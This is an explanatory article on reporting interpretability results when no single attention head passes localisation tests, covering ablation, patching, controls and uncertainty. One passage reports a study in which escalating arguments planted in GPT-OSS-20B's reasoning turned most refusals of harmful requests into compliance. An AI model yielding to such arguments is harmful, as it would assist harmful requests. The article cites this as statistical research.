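# Reporting interpretability results when no single model component passes localisation tests

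## What localisation tests are and how every component can fail them

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by studying the computations inside it. Much of this work is localisation, in which researchers choose one behaviour of a model, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and look for the parts of the model that produce it. They remove or replace one part at a time and measure what changes. Some searches succeed. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes how researchers traced a small two-layer model's continuation of repeated sequences (A B C A B, then C) to two kinds of part working together. Other searches find no part that passes every test. This result is awkward to report because quite different facts about a model can produce it, and it is easily mistaken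 for proof of one of them.

### Components and behaviour scores

Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a long list of numbers for each token. These lists make up the residual stream. The stream passes through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from one token's position to another's, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position on its own. Every head and every MLP takes the residual stream as input and adds its output back to it. Leaving aside a rescaling step called layer normalisation, the stream after the last layer $L$ is therefore a sum:

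$$h_L = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{L}\left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the numerical form of the input, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $\mathrm{MLP}_k$ the output of that layer's MLP. A final linear step turns $h_L$ into a score for every possible next token, the token's logit. Because the step is linear, each head and each MLP adds its own amount to each logit, a decomposition that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) work through in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. (The separation is less clean than it looks. Later heads work on what earlier ones have added, so removing one term of the sum changes others.)

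A component is any part of a model that researchers can intervene on separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a neuron (a single number inside a layer). A study's unit is the kind of component it divides the model into. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) compares possible units. Whole layers are few and easy to search but too coarse to explain much. Researchers can list heads and neurons and test them one by one, but most respond to several unrelated things. Directions, which are weighted combinations of neurons, often match a single concept better. But there are infinitely many, so researchers usually have to train an extra tool to find them, and the tool may learn something that was never in the model.

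A study also needs a numerical score for the behaviour. In a common example, a competent model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". The score is then the logit difference, which is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust this score over the alternatives when they disagree, because it registers partial contributions that a right-or-wrong measure would miss. Researchers usually compare a clean prompt, on which the model shows the behaviour, with a corrupted prompt, altered just enough to break it. The score on the clean prompt minus the score on the corrupted one is the total effect that researchers try to account for.

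### Ablation and activation patching

Ablation replaces a component's output during a run of the model and lets the rest of the computation proceed. The replacement may be zeros, the component's average output over many prompts, or its output on some other prompt. If $M$ is the behaviour score, the effect of ablating a component is

$$s = M(\text{normal run}) - M(\text{run with the output replaced})$$

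A head can fail an ablation test with one replacement value and pass it with another. Mueller and colleagues warn that the choice of value changes which components appear influential. Zeros can push a network into states it never normally enters. *reward-lens* (2026), a paper on a software library for models that rate answers, recommends them only where no contrasting pair of prompts is available.

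Activation patching copies a component's activation, meaning the numbers it outputs, from one run of the model into another. To find where a model handles landmarks, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest running it on "The Louvre is in" and saving the activations, then running it on "The Colosseum is in" while overwriting one component's activation with the saved one. The experimenter measures how far the logits move from "Rome" towards "Paris", and repeats this for each component of interest. Because the prompts share their language and grammar, the comparison leaves out the components that handle those things, whereas ablation with zeros would disrupt everything a component does.

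Patching can be done in two directions. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run, which is also a form of ablation, shows whether the behaviour breaks, while copying a clean activation into the corrupted run shows whether it returns.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A localisation test checks whether a component has a stated causal role in a behaviour. A component is necessary if removing it damages the behaviour. Barez and colleagues score necessity as the fraction of the behaviour score that ablation destroys:

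$$\text{necessity} = 1 - \frac{M(\text{component ablated})}{M(\text{normal run})}$$

They also recommend comparing the results with ablations of random components of matched size, since damage alone proves little. This comparison can determine whether a set of components passes. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) reports tests of 12 sets of 100 heads in models that process images and text. Each set was compared with 20 random sets that had the same number of heads in each layer. The four sets chosen by attention from the words of the query beat all 20 of their random counterparts on necessity. None of the sets chosen by attention from the last token did, including the one selected with an earlier method's own settings.

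A component is sufficient for a behaviour if supplying its activation restores that behaviour, but a claim of sufficiency always needs to state the setting of the test. In the patching test above, the rest of the model keeps running on the corrupted prompt and can contribute to the behaviour. Barez and colleagues use a stricter sense, in which researchers replace all activations outside the component and measure how much of the behaviour it produces alone, so a head can pass the patching test but fail this one.

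A component can be necessary for a behaviour without being sufficient, or sufficient without being necessary, as a toy circuit from Heimersheim and Nanda shows. Suppose component C becomes active only when A and B are both active. Corrupting either A or B breaks the behaviour, so each is necessary. But restoring only one of them in a corrupted run does nothing, so neither is sufficient. If C instead becomes active when either A or B is active, restoring one is sufficient, but neither is necessary because corrupting one leaves the other working. A and B are part of the mechanism in both circuits, yet a rule that requires each component to be both necessary and sufficient rejects them and accepts only C.

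Specificity means the intervention affects the target behaviour more than it affects control behaviours. Without this check, a head whose removal garbles all text would appear to be specialised for completing names. Barez and colleagues divide the size of the effect on the target by the summed sizes of the effects on the target and the controls. A head that changes the target by 0.6 logits and a single control task by 0.2 scores 0.75, and a head that changes both equally scores 0.5.

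All these results are established only for the prompts and interventions that produced them. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about positive findings. If ablating a set of components changes a behaviour, the result shows that the ablation affects the behaviour on those prompts, but not whether other parts of the model also produce it. Many studies therefore need a further test that repeats the measurement on rephrased prompts.

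### Pass rules

A pass rule turns the results of several tests into a verdict on a component. The strict rule, which matters most here, requires a component to pass every test. Such requirements are common for circuits, which are sets of connected components. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) sets out three: a circuit should roughly match the full model's performance on a task, include all the information critical to that task, and be as small as possible.

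*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (Li, Khargonekar and Shen, 2026) applies a test with two numerical thresholds to Pythia-410M, a language model with 384 attention heads. The prompts contain long strings of the symbols B and C, and changing the counts shifts the model's preference between two answer words. For a set of heads to pass, ablating them must remove at least 85% of that shift, and patching them with average outputs from the opposite count condition must score at least 0.70 on recovery. The paper requires both because ablation may merely disrupt the model, while patching may move the answer even if other heads could have sustained it. When all the B symbols came first, a single head passed, with 90.6% of the shift removed and a recovery score of 0.974.

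That result is unusually tidy. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at the same time, and typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Since whole circuits seldom meet all three criteria, it is unsurprising that single components often fail to meet them.

### An invented example

The following case is invented, numbers included, and serves as the running example. A team studies a language model with 144 attention heads. The behaviour score is a logit difference, and the total effect, clean input minus corrupted input, is 4.0 logits. The team runs its tests on 100 held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in choosing the tests or their settings. Every head goes through four tests:

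- Ablation: the team replaces the head's output in the clean run and measures how far the score falls.
- Patching in: the team copies the head's clean activation into the corrupted run and measures how much of the 4.0 logits returns.
- Specificity: the team compares the head's effect on the behaviour with its effect on a control task.
- Replication: the team checks whether the head's effects recur on rephrased prompts.

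A head must pass all four tests. None of the 144 does.

### Five situations behind an empty list

Many heads may each contribute a little. If 40 heads each supplied 0.1 logits, together they would account for the full 4.0, yet all of them would fail a test with any threshold above 0.1. The list of passes would then not distinguish those 40 heads from the 104 that supply nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda describe the same problem with right-or-wrong scores, where many components contribute but a cut-off can make real contributors look unimportant, or give all the credit to the one that happens to push the result past it.

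Some heads may be redundant, like A and B in the circuit that needs only one of them. Ablating either head changes little while the other keeps working, and in some models later heads also change their output to offset the loss. Both redundant heads therefore fail the ablation test, and under a strict rule, failing this one test is enough to classify them with idle heads.

A mechanism may be compact only in units other than the ones tested. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using one head, which copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron, which combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". The neuron passes both patching tests, but the head fails the sufficiency test. A team that tested only heads would find no component that passes both tests, even though the circuit has only two parts. Tests of individual components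 can also miss a concept that the model represents as a direction across many neurons. Testing only heads therefore can't distinguish a compact mechanism in neurons or directions from the absence of any compact mechanism.

The tests themselves may be too weak or faulty to detect a real component. With noisy scores, 100 prompts may be too few to distinguish a modest effect from chance, and a poor control can do as much harm. *Inherited Heads* (Das, 2026) compared chosen heads with random ones in models that process speech. On one model, five random draws differed by up to 0.642 in accuracy, enough that comparing the chosen heads with a single draw could reverse the conclusion. A head that fails because of a weak or faulty test gets the same result as a head with no effect.

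Finally, the thresholds may be too high. A head that supplied 1.5 of the 4.0 logits would be a substantial finding but would still fail a rule that required 2.0. Li and colleagues had a similar result with a set of heads. With the C symbols first, they used all 12 heads that their search allowed, and ablating them removed 65.5% of the shift, against about 4% for random heads matched by layer. The set scored 0.759 on recovery, well above the threshold, but failed on removal. Reporting only that it failed would not distinguish it from a set that has no effect, and Barez and colleagues concede that thresholds of this kind may lack theoretical grounding. Requiring four passes at once makes the standard even stricter.

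These situations can occur together. For example, a model may have redundant heads that each have a modest effect, and the test may be too noisy to detect those effects.

Someone who reads only that none of the 144 heads passed cannot tell which situation holds. The reader first needs to know whether the tests could have found a component if there were one, because the other numbers are worthless if they could not. The reader also needs the measured effect of all 144 heads, with the uncertainty of each, to judge whether the effects are demonstrably small or merely unproven. A table of tests passed and failed separates a head that missed one test from a head that missed all four. Results on single heads cannot show how many heads share the behaviour or whether some can substitute for others, so the reader also needs experiments on groups of heads. The reader needs all of this to judge whether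 the evidence supports a statement that the behaviour is spread over many heads, that a proposed mechanism is absent, or neither.

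## Checking that the tests could have found a component

Before reporting that no component passed, researchers need to check that the intervention changes only the intended component, that the behaviour score has room to rise or fall, and that the whole procedure finds a component already known to matter.

If a test fails one of these checks, its result is invalid, not negative, and counts neither for nor against the component. Under the strict rule in the running example, a head that failed any valid test is still ruled out. But a head that passed three tests and "failed" an invalid fourth is still undecided, and it is a mistake to count it among the failures.

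### Does the intervention remove one head?

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, audited an existing piece of code for ablating heads in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. In each layer the heads compute outputs $z_1$ to $z_{12}$. The model lays these end to end, multiplies them by a matrix $W_O$ (the output projection) and adds the result to the residual stream. Leaving out a constant term, the result is

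$$W_O\,[z_1; z_2; \dots; z_{12}] = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{(h)} z_h$$

where $W_O^{(h)}$ is the part of the matrix that multiplies head $h$. To ablate head 3, the code should set $z_3$ to zero before the multiplication. Instead it zeroed the third twelfth of the result. By then every number is a sum over all 12 heads, so the code removed a slice of the whole layer's output and recorded the damage under head 3. It raised no error, and it returned a plausible number for each of the 144 heads.

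Huang compared this code with a corrected version on a copying task. Each prompt consists of four common words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the correct next word is the fourth. The effects that the two versions measured for GPT-2's 144 heads were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.057, where 1 would be perfect agreement), and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. The lists did not overlap for DistilGPT2 either, a smaller related model with 72 heads, where r was 0.001. The faulty code could easily have made a head that GPT-2 relies on for copying appear to have no effect.

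This check takes little effort. Huang's code runs automatic tests before the experiment. They confirm that the ablation zeroes the chosen head's slice, that it leaves every other input to the projection unchanged, and that the original output returns once the ablation is switched off.

A numerical check can also be too lenient. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, split what OLMo-3-7B-Instruct writes along one direction, associated with refusing requests, into shares for each head and MLP. The shares should have added up to about 1 but came to 3.05, because the calculation left out the rescaling that OLMo-3 applies to each block's output before adding it to the residual stream. The existing check only required a total of at least 0.90, so 3.05 passed. A two-sided check, from 0.90 to 1.10, caught the error, and including the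 rescaling brought the total to 0.9999.

### Does the score have room to move?

GPT-2 small answered none of Huang's 200 arithmetic questions correctly. Ablation can't lower an accuracy of 0.0%, so every head would fail an accuracy-based test on that task. On the copying task, the model scored 99.5%, so accuracy could reveal a large loss. But it would miss a head whose removal made the model much less sure of the right word without changing its first choice. Huang therefore measured the log-probability of the right answer, which could still fall on both tasks. It averaged −7.44 nats on arithmetic and −0.83 on copying (a nat is the unit of a natural logarithm). Patching in clean activations has the opposite problem, because they can restore little if the model already does well on the corrupted prompts.

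Graded scores can get stuck too. Reblitz-Richardson swapped the content of requests inside Llama-3.1-8B and measured the change in a refusal score. The changes went in both directions, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31, whereas OLMo showed a clear change of −0.083. The same patch moved Llama's moral judgements consistently, so the patch worked. The refusal score was stuck because Llama already refused 83–100% of these requests. Measuring a second outcome that the same intervention should move helps distinguish a stuck score from a faulty intervention.

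One of Reblitz-Richardson's negative results later reversed. The experiment started the reasoning of GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an argument that a harmful request was acceptable. None of seven refusals turned into compliance, which suggested that the model's decision was already fixed. But zero out of seven is compatible with a true rate as high as about 43%, and the model refused these particular requests very firmly. When the experiment used a series of increasingly strong arguments, the strongest turned 6 of 10 refusals into compliance, and 5 of 10 when repeated.

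Researchers can also measure a score's range directly, as *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* does for models that answer questions about a grid of four pictures. A blank image gives the bottom of the range, and naming the correct picture in the prompt gives the top. The two values were 0.237 and 0.993 with photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection, but 0.230 and 0.282 with questions from the SpatialRGPT benchmark. The second range was narrow because the markers that the questions referred to were lost when the images were combined, so hardly any effect could have appeared, whichever heads the researchers chose. A report of failed components should give both ends of the range beside the results.

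### Why one random control set is not enough

Once the intervention and the score were sound, Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on 100 copying prompts and measured them again on 100 others. Their mean effect was 0.412 nats. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, with a mean effect of 0.029, and another 1,000 sets with the same number of heads from each layer, with a mean of 0.051. (These controls needed no extra runs of the model, because the score for a set is the average of single-head effects that Huang had already measured.) If $k$ of $B$ control sets do at least as well as the chosen set, then

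$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

No control set matched the chosen heads, which gives p = 0.001 for both comparisons.

To test whether the chosen heads were specific to copying, Huang subtracted each head's effect on arithmetic from its effect on copying. The chosen heads had a mean difference of 0.139 nats, within the range that contained 90% of the random sets (−0.130 to 0.163; p = 0.078). Huang had committed to reporting one larger run, with 500 examples per task, whatever it showed. In that run the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274), though the chosen heads still affected copying more than both kinds of control did (p = 0.001). The heads therefore matter more for copying than arbitrary heads do, but there is no good evidence on GPT-2 that they matter for copying in particular.

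A strict rule would reject these five heads, and this time the failure is valid. The ablation was correct, the score was graded, and the same procedure found specificity on DistilGPT2 (p = 0.001), so a pass was possible. Huang leaves open the possibility that some of the measured damage may come from using zeros as the replacement value.

With a single control set, $B$ is 1 and the formula cannot give a p below 0.5, however well the chosen heads do. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* reports that two earlier studies of visual heads each relied on a single control set. The new study built its 12 sets of heads by crossing two kinds of question, three choices of which tokens' attention to read, and two image collections. It put every set through both the necessity test and a steering test. Steering forces the heads to attend to one picture in the grid. The score is the probability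 of the right answer when the heads attend to the right picture, minus its probability when they attend to a wrong one.

Random sets drawn from the same layers scored from −0.34 to +0.84 on steering. One of the 12 chosen sets scored 0.148, which would have looked like a clear success if compared only with a random set near the bottom of that range, or a clear failure if compared only with one near the top. Its own 20 control sets averaged 0.147. None of the 12 sets steered significantly better than its controls.

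Even 20 control draws can be too few, because the lowest p-value they allow is 0.048, which cannot remain significant after correction for testing 12 sets. The study therefore drew 250 controls for each of the two sets with the strongest necessity results. Both sets exceeded all 250 controls, by 17 to 19 standard deviations, and the corrected p-value was 0.048.

The negative steering result may come from the intervention. The study used the same strength as earlier work, adding 10,000 to the heads' raw attention scores or subtracting 10,000 from them. In a pilot with a strength of 3, two of the chosen sets scored 0.869 and 0.789, while their random controls averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The pilot had only five random sets per chosen set, so the lowest possible p-value is 1/6, and it can't establish whether the strength caused the failure. But it is reason enough to report only that steering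 failed at a strength of 10,000.

### Can the procedure find something known?

A positive control is a component or direction that should pass the localisation tests. Researchers put it through the same procedure as the candidates. If the control fails, the candidates' failure is very weak evidence against them.

Reblitz-Richardson tested whether directions in OLMo-3 lie in the part of the residual stream that carries moral content. As a control, the test included directions built from moral content. At the last token before the model's reply, these scored 0.40–0.47, below the 95th percentile for random directions (0.557). The result at that token is invalid, because a low score there can't distinguish a direction unrelated to morality from a known moral one. The same control passes at the tokens that carry the text of the request, so the problem is limited to that one position.

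A positive control can fail because of a problem with the control itself. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests features from sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into many learned directions. Each feature had an apparent link to a particular next word, and the test measured whether ablating the feature hurt prediction of that word more than prediction elsewhere. The positive control was to ablate the direction that most directly raises the word's logit. The results for four layers of two small Pythia language models are below.

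| Model and layer | Controls detected | Controls with the effect the wrong way round | Features that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, layer 4 | 79% | 0% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M, layer 8 | 100% | 0% | 54% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 16 | 55% | 19% | 58% |
| Pythia-410M, layer 8 | 7% | 93% | 42% |

In the smaller model, the test detected 90% of the controls overall but supported only 40% of the features. If the features had acted on their words as strongly as the controls did, far more should have passed, so poor sensitivity probably does not explain most of the failures. In the larger model, the control failed because removing the direction often hurt other predictions more than the intended one. The test clearly works to some degree at layer 8 of that model, because 42% of the features passed it, but we don't know how many real effects it missed.

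Some positive controls come from circuits that researchers have already worked out by hand. The best known is GPT-2 small's circuit for the name-completion task ("Mary" or "John"). *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (2026) calls it the closest thing to ground truth in a realistic language model, and shows that the choice of corrupted prompts can hide part of it. The original study's corrupted prompts reveal the circuit's four induction heads, which help detect that a name has occurred before, and rank one of them second. Corrupted prompts made by swapping names symmetrically leave all four outside the top 26 on a standard patching score. A team that first tested its prompts on this circuit would notice the problem.

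Sometimes the controls in an ablation study show that the test can detect damage, even if nobody planned them for that purpose. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (2026) found that in Geneformer, a model of gene activity, removing up to 50 heads thought to carry regulatory information did no significant damage, while removing random heads did. The null result for the proposed heads is much more informative because the test could evidently detect damage.

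### Estimating a detection rate

Passing a positive control shows that the procedure can find an effect as large as the control's, but it may still miss smaller ones. *Not all generalisation failures can be bought back* (2026) describes a clean null result in an analysis of physiological recordings from individual people. All the positive controls had passed, but a later calculation showed that 30 trials per person were too few to detect any plausible effect.

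A report needs a detection rate for each effect size. The team in the running example could estimate these rates by planting effects. It would pick a head that does little and add a vector to the head's output on clean prompts, scaled to raise the logit difference by a known amount. It would then run the full pipeline, including all four tests and the pass rule, and record whether the head passes. It would do this 200 times at each size, with different heads and prompts. Suppose it got these invented counts:

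| Planted effect (logits) | Heads recovered out of 200 | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 14 | 7% |
| 0.4 | 96 | 48% |
| 0.6 | 170 | 85% |
| 0.8 | 194 | 97% |

With 200 trials, the 85% detection rate is uncertain by about five points either way. The minimum detectable effect, which is the smallest effect the pipeline finds reliably (say, 80% of the time), is a little below 0.6 logits. Reblitz-Richardson wants it stated in the same sentence as any null result. At that threshold, if 40 heads supplied 0.1 logits each, nearly all of them would have failed the tests.

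Detection rates often rise steeply with effect size, so calling a test "sensitive" tells the reader very little unless the report also gives the size of effect it can detect. *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations* (2026) added effects of known size to data on defences for AI agents and simulated 2,000 comparisons at each size. For one agent, the test detected a one-point effect 10.0% of the time, a three-point effect 65.0% of the time and a five-point effect every time.

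Running the whole pipeline matters because each step can miss real components, and the misses add up. If each of four tests detects a real head 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, all four detect it only 66% of the time ($0.9^4$). The search for candidates also misses some. In simulated physical systems with a known right answer, the tests in *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* accepted the answer in all 24 cases when the researchers supplied it, but in only 17 when it had to be estimated first.

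Another way to count recoveries is to run the tests on models with a known circuit. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) describes InterpBench, a collection of such models. Its makers compile a short program into the weights of a transformer, then train a second transformer to carry out the same computation with weights more like those of an ordinary model. Circuits worked out by hand in real models can also be used, although they are small. *S^3martCirc* (2026), a method for finding circuits automatically, recovered four of the eight parts of a known circuit for predicting acronyms. The recovery rate is 50%, but with only eight parts the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 84%.

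The checks need a trial run as well. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* (2026) describes a project that used language models as measuring instruments and stopped two campaigns because the instruments had failed a reliability check. Nobody had tried out the thresholds beforehand, and they turned out to be impossible for any instrument of that kind to meet. The pilot that exposed one of the faults cost three yuan, but it was run only after 52,988 measurement attempts had been recorded. The paper advises simulating a healthy instrument and a degraded one, and fixing the threshold only if the healthy one passes at least 90% of the time and the degraded one at most 10%. Fixing the threshold in advance also stops a team from declaring a test invalid because it dislikes the result.

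### Planted effects may be easier to find

A planted effect may be easier to detect than a natural one. In the example above, the planted effect sits in a single head, acts directly on the logits and appears on every clean prompt. A natural mechanism may work through several later heads, appear only on some prompts or have a backup. A pipeline could therefore find nearly every planted head and still miss most natural mechanisms.

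*Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) presents a method for detecting from a model's activations whether it has memorised a benchmark. In simulation, the method reached a detection rate of 80% when memorisation shifted accuracy by one or two points. It detected nothing in real models that others had deliberately trained on benchmark questions. The method subtracts an estimate of how much two sets of questions differ as text. The feature behind that estimate was exactly what made the texts differ in the simulations, but it was only a rough stand-in for the differences in real text. The correction also varied 1.30 to 1.56 times as much as the chance variation against which Braun tested the result.

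A detection rate measured on planted effects is probably optimistic. It is hard to know by how much because, as *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* points out, there is no established way to obtain provably correct circuits for real models. Teams can make the estimate more realistic by planting effects that are harder to detect, such as one that reaches the output only through a later head, and by including a natural circuit that was worked out by hand. A failed trial is still informative despite this bias, because if a pipeline cannot recover even an easy planted effect, nobody should draw conclusions from its failure to find a natural one.

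When the tests recover the planted effects, the team should limit its claim to effects similar to those it planted. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) limits any negative result to the intervention, the place in the model, the outcome and the strength that the researchers tested. In the running example, the team could report that its pipeline recovered 85% of planted single-head effects of 0.6 logits, and would therefore probably have found a head with a direct effect of that size on these prompts. It could not claim this for a head that supplies 0.2 logits, or for one that has a backup.

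## Reporting every component's effect with its uncertainty

Once a team has shown that its pipeline works, the most useful thing it can publish about 144 failed heads is a table of each head's measured effect and its uncertainty. A list of passes shows only which heads met a single threshold, and in the running example that list is empty. With the table, readers who find the threshold too high can apply their own. They can also see whether the failed heads' effects are near zero or just below the threshold.

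### The paired effect

Researchers compute the effect of an ablation prompt by prompt. For prompt $i$, the paired effect $d_i$ is the behaviour score in the normal run minus the score in the run with the head ablated. (For patching in, it is the patched score minus the corrupted score.) The average over $n$ prompts and its standard error are

$$\bar d = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i, \qquad \mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_{i}(d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

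The standard error is roughly how far the average would move if the team drew another $n$ prompts of the same kind. Adding and subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the average gives a 90% interval, which tests for negligible effects usually require. Head A, one of the 144 heads, has an ablation effect of 0.22 logits with a standard error of 0.06, so its 90% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.32.

Working with differences matters a great deal here. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formulas for two models that answer the same questions, and they apply equally well to one model with and without a head:

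$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar d) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(M_{\text{normal}}) + \mathrm{Var}(M_{\text{ablated}}) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(M_{\text{normal}}, M_{\text{ablated}})}{n}$$

Some prompts are easy for the model whether or not head A is working, so the two scores have a large positive covariance. Suppose both scores have a standard deviation of 2.0 logits across prompts and a correlation of 0.955. The paired standard error is 0.06. For the same runs, a team that ignored the pairing would get a standard error of 0.28 and an interval from −0.25 to 0.69.

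A bare "±" in a table is ambiguous because some papers use it for the standard deviation and others for the standard error. For head A's effect, the standard deviation across prompts is 0.6, ten times the standard error. The standard deviation is also worth reporting, with a label, because a head with an average effect of 0.22 and a standard deviation of 0.6 probably helps on some prompts and has no effect, or even a harmful one, on others.

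### Why shares of the total effect can blow up

Head A's share of the total effect is 0.22 / 4.0, or 5.5%. Shares let readers compare heads across models whose scores have different scales, but they are unstable when the total effect is small. Suppose a head has the same effect, 0.2 logits, on two prompts. If the total effect is 4.0 on the first and 0.1 on the second, the head's shares are 5% and 200%, which average to about 103%. Dividing the average effect by the average total gives 9.8%. This second method is much safer, but it also fails if the average total is close to zero.

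Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some extreme scores to dividing by a prompt's total effect. Their score is the distance between 1 and the share of a behaviour that a circuit reproduces, so a perfect circuit scores 0. On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, most prompts from one template scored well, but one reached about 20. When they varied the circuit's size, the same prompt scored 0.267 with 31 edges (connections between components) and around 80 with a larger circuit. The extreme scores usually came from prompts with a total effect near zero. The gap between the circuit and the full model before division tended to be smaller on those prompts, so the circuits had not failed badly there.

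Ratios are also affected by noise in both the numerator and the denominator. Mazaheri (2026), in *Gathered, Not Admitted*, patched activations between prompts in Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight language model, and estimated how much of a patch's influence on the answer ran through one direction. At one layer, the estimated share was 45.8%, 33.3% and 43.9% in three repeats that differed only in which inputs supplied the activations. Mazaheri calls this share the least stable quantity in the paper and reports it only as a range. Mazaheri also reports the absolute difference beside every ratio and does not compute ratios whose denominators are close to zero. Both are good practices for a table of head effects.

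### Prompts, paraphrases and the bootstrap

The standard error above assumes that the prompts are independent, but paraphrases of one sentence are not, nor are several questions about one passage. Treating them as independent makes the interval too narrow. Miller's correction for such clusters raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 percentage points on DROP, a reading-comprehension test in which questions share passages, and from 0.86 to 1.62 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics questions into many languages.

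If each item appears in $m$ wordings, and effects on two wordings of the same item have correlation $\rho$, the variance grows by a factor of $1 + (m-1)\rho$. Head A's standard error of 0.06 is calculated as if the 100 prompts were independent. If they were instead 25 sentences in four wordings each, with a correlation of 0.8, the factor would be 3.4 and the standard error about 0.11. The interval would then run from 0.04 to 0.40.

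The bootstrap handles the same problem by simulation. The team draws 25 sentences at random from its 25, with replacement, so some can appear more than once and others not at all. It includes all the wordings of a sentence each time that sentence is drawn. The team then recomputes the average effect, repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and uses the 5th and 95th percentiles of the results as the ends of a 90% interval. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a plain average because the formula is enough. The bootstrap is more useful for a share, because the team recomputes the numerator and denominator together for each resample.

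The choice of what to resample affects the width of the intervals. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) resamples 20 items and keeps all 84 of each item's generated answers together. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, resampling whole groups of related comparisons gave intervals 11–27% wider than resampling single comparisons from the same data.

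Bootstrap intervals are unreliable when there are very few independent items. *Commutator Memory* (2026) reports six effects, each measured in 30 trials from only three random seeds. Resampling the trials as if they were independent gave six intervals that excluded zero, but resampling the seeds gave only three. The paper does not treat even those three as formal 95% intervals, which is right because three seeds allow only ten different resamples.

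An average over wordings can also hide differences between them. Wu and colleagues identified a circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts built from several templates. The circuits formed two groups, matching two groups of templates, with almost no overlap between the groups. A head with an effect of 0.44 on half the templates and none on the rest would average 0.22, the same as head A. If a study uses several templates, the table should give the effect for each one.

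### The inputs that supply replacement activations

Patching needs a donor, the input whose activation the experimenter copies into the run. Usually a random seed decides which donor goes with which prompt, and the paper reports only one assignment. Mazaheri tested how much the choice of assignment matters when a model tracks objects as they swap places. The test used 140 instances and 42 components, including single heads, whole attention blocks, MLPs and the residual stream at various layers. Within each assignment, Mazaheri used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to limit the expected share of false positives among the components declared significant to 5%.

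Four donor assignments gave 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components out of 42. Only 14 were significant in all four, so a paper that used a single assignment would have reported between 7% and 64% more components than those 14. Another 12 were significant in some assignments but not others, and ten of those were single heads in layer 39 with effects between 0.001 and 0.005 in size on a scale from 0 to 1. The results for whole attention blocks and for the residual stream were stable. Mazaheri knows of no earlier patching study that reports this sensitivity.

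The 14 survivors may leave out components with real effects, because "significant in every assignment" is another strict pass rule, like the four tests in the running example. One of the unstable heads had effects of 0.0028, 0.0020, 0.0012 and 0.0036 across the four assignments. All four are small and positive, but readers couldn't tell that from "significant in two of four". A table of effects should give the range across assignments, or at least say that its values come from a single assignment.

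### Random seeds

When a seed determines which prompts or donors are used, the variation it causes counts as prompt or donor variation. A training seed is a separate source of variation because it sets a model's random starting weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained up to 50 copies of the same small transformer from different starting weights. They matched each head to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. Middle layers were generally the least stable. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but only about 0.70 in layer 5.

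A head in a middle layer may have no clear counterpart in a retrained model. Head A's interval describes only one trained network, even if the team adds more prompts. To draw conclusions about every model trained the same way, the team would need several trained models, each counted as one independent item.

### The type of ablation

Changing the replacement value can move an estimate by much more than its standard error. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) attributes this to two kinds of damage. Deletion removes information the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing inserts misleading information, which may make the model treat the prompt as a different one or push later layers into states that did not occur in training. A measured effect includes both, but only deletion reflects the component's own contribution.

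Their remedy, optimal ablation, replaces the component's output with the constant that does the least damage, which they find by gradient descent. Damage here means the difference between the ablated model's predictions and the full model's. They compared optimal ablation with five other replacements on every head and MLP of GPT-2 small, using the name-completion task. The counterfactual replacement is the component's output on the same sentence with different names.

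| Replacement value | Damage from the optimal constant as a share of damage from this value (median component) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean output | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Output on a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
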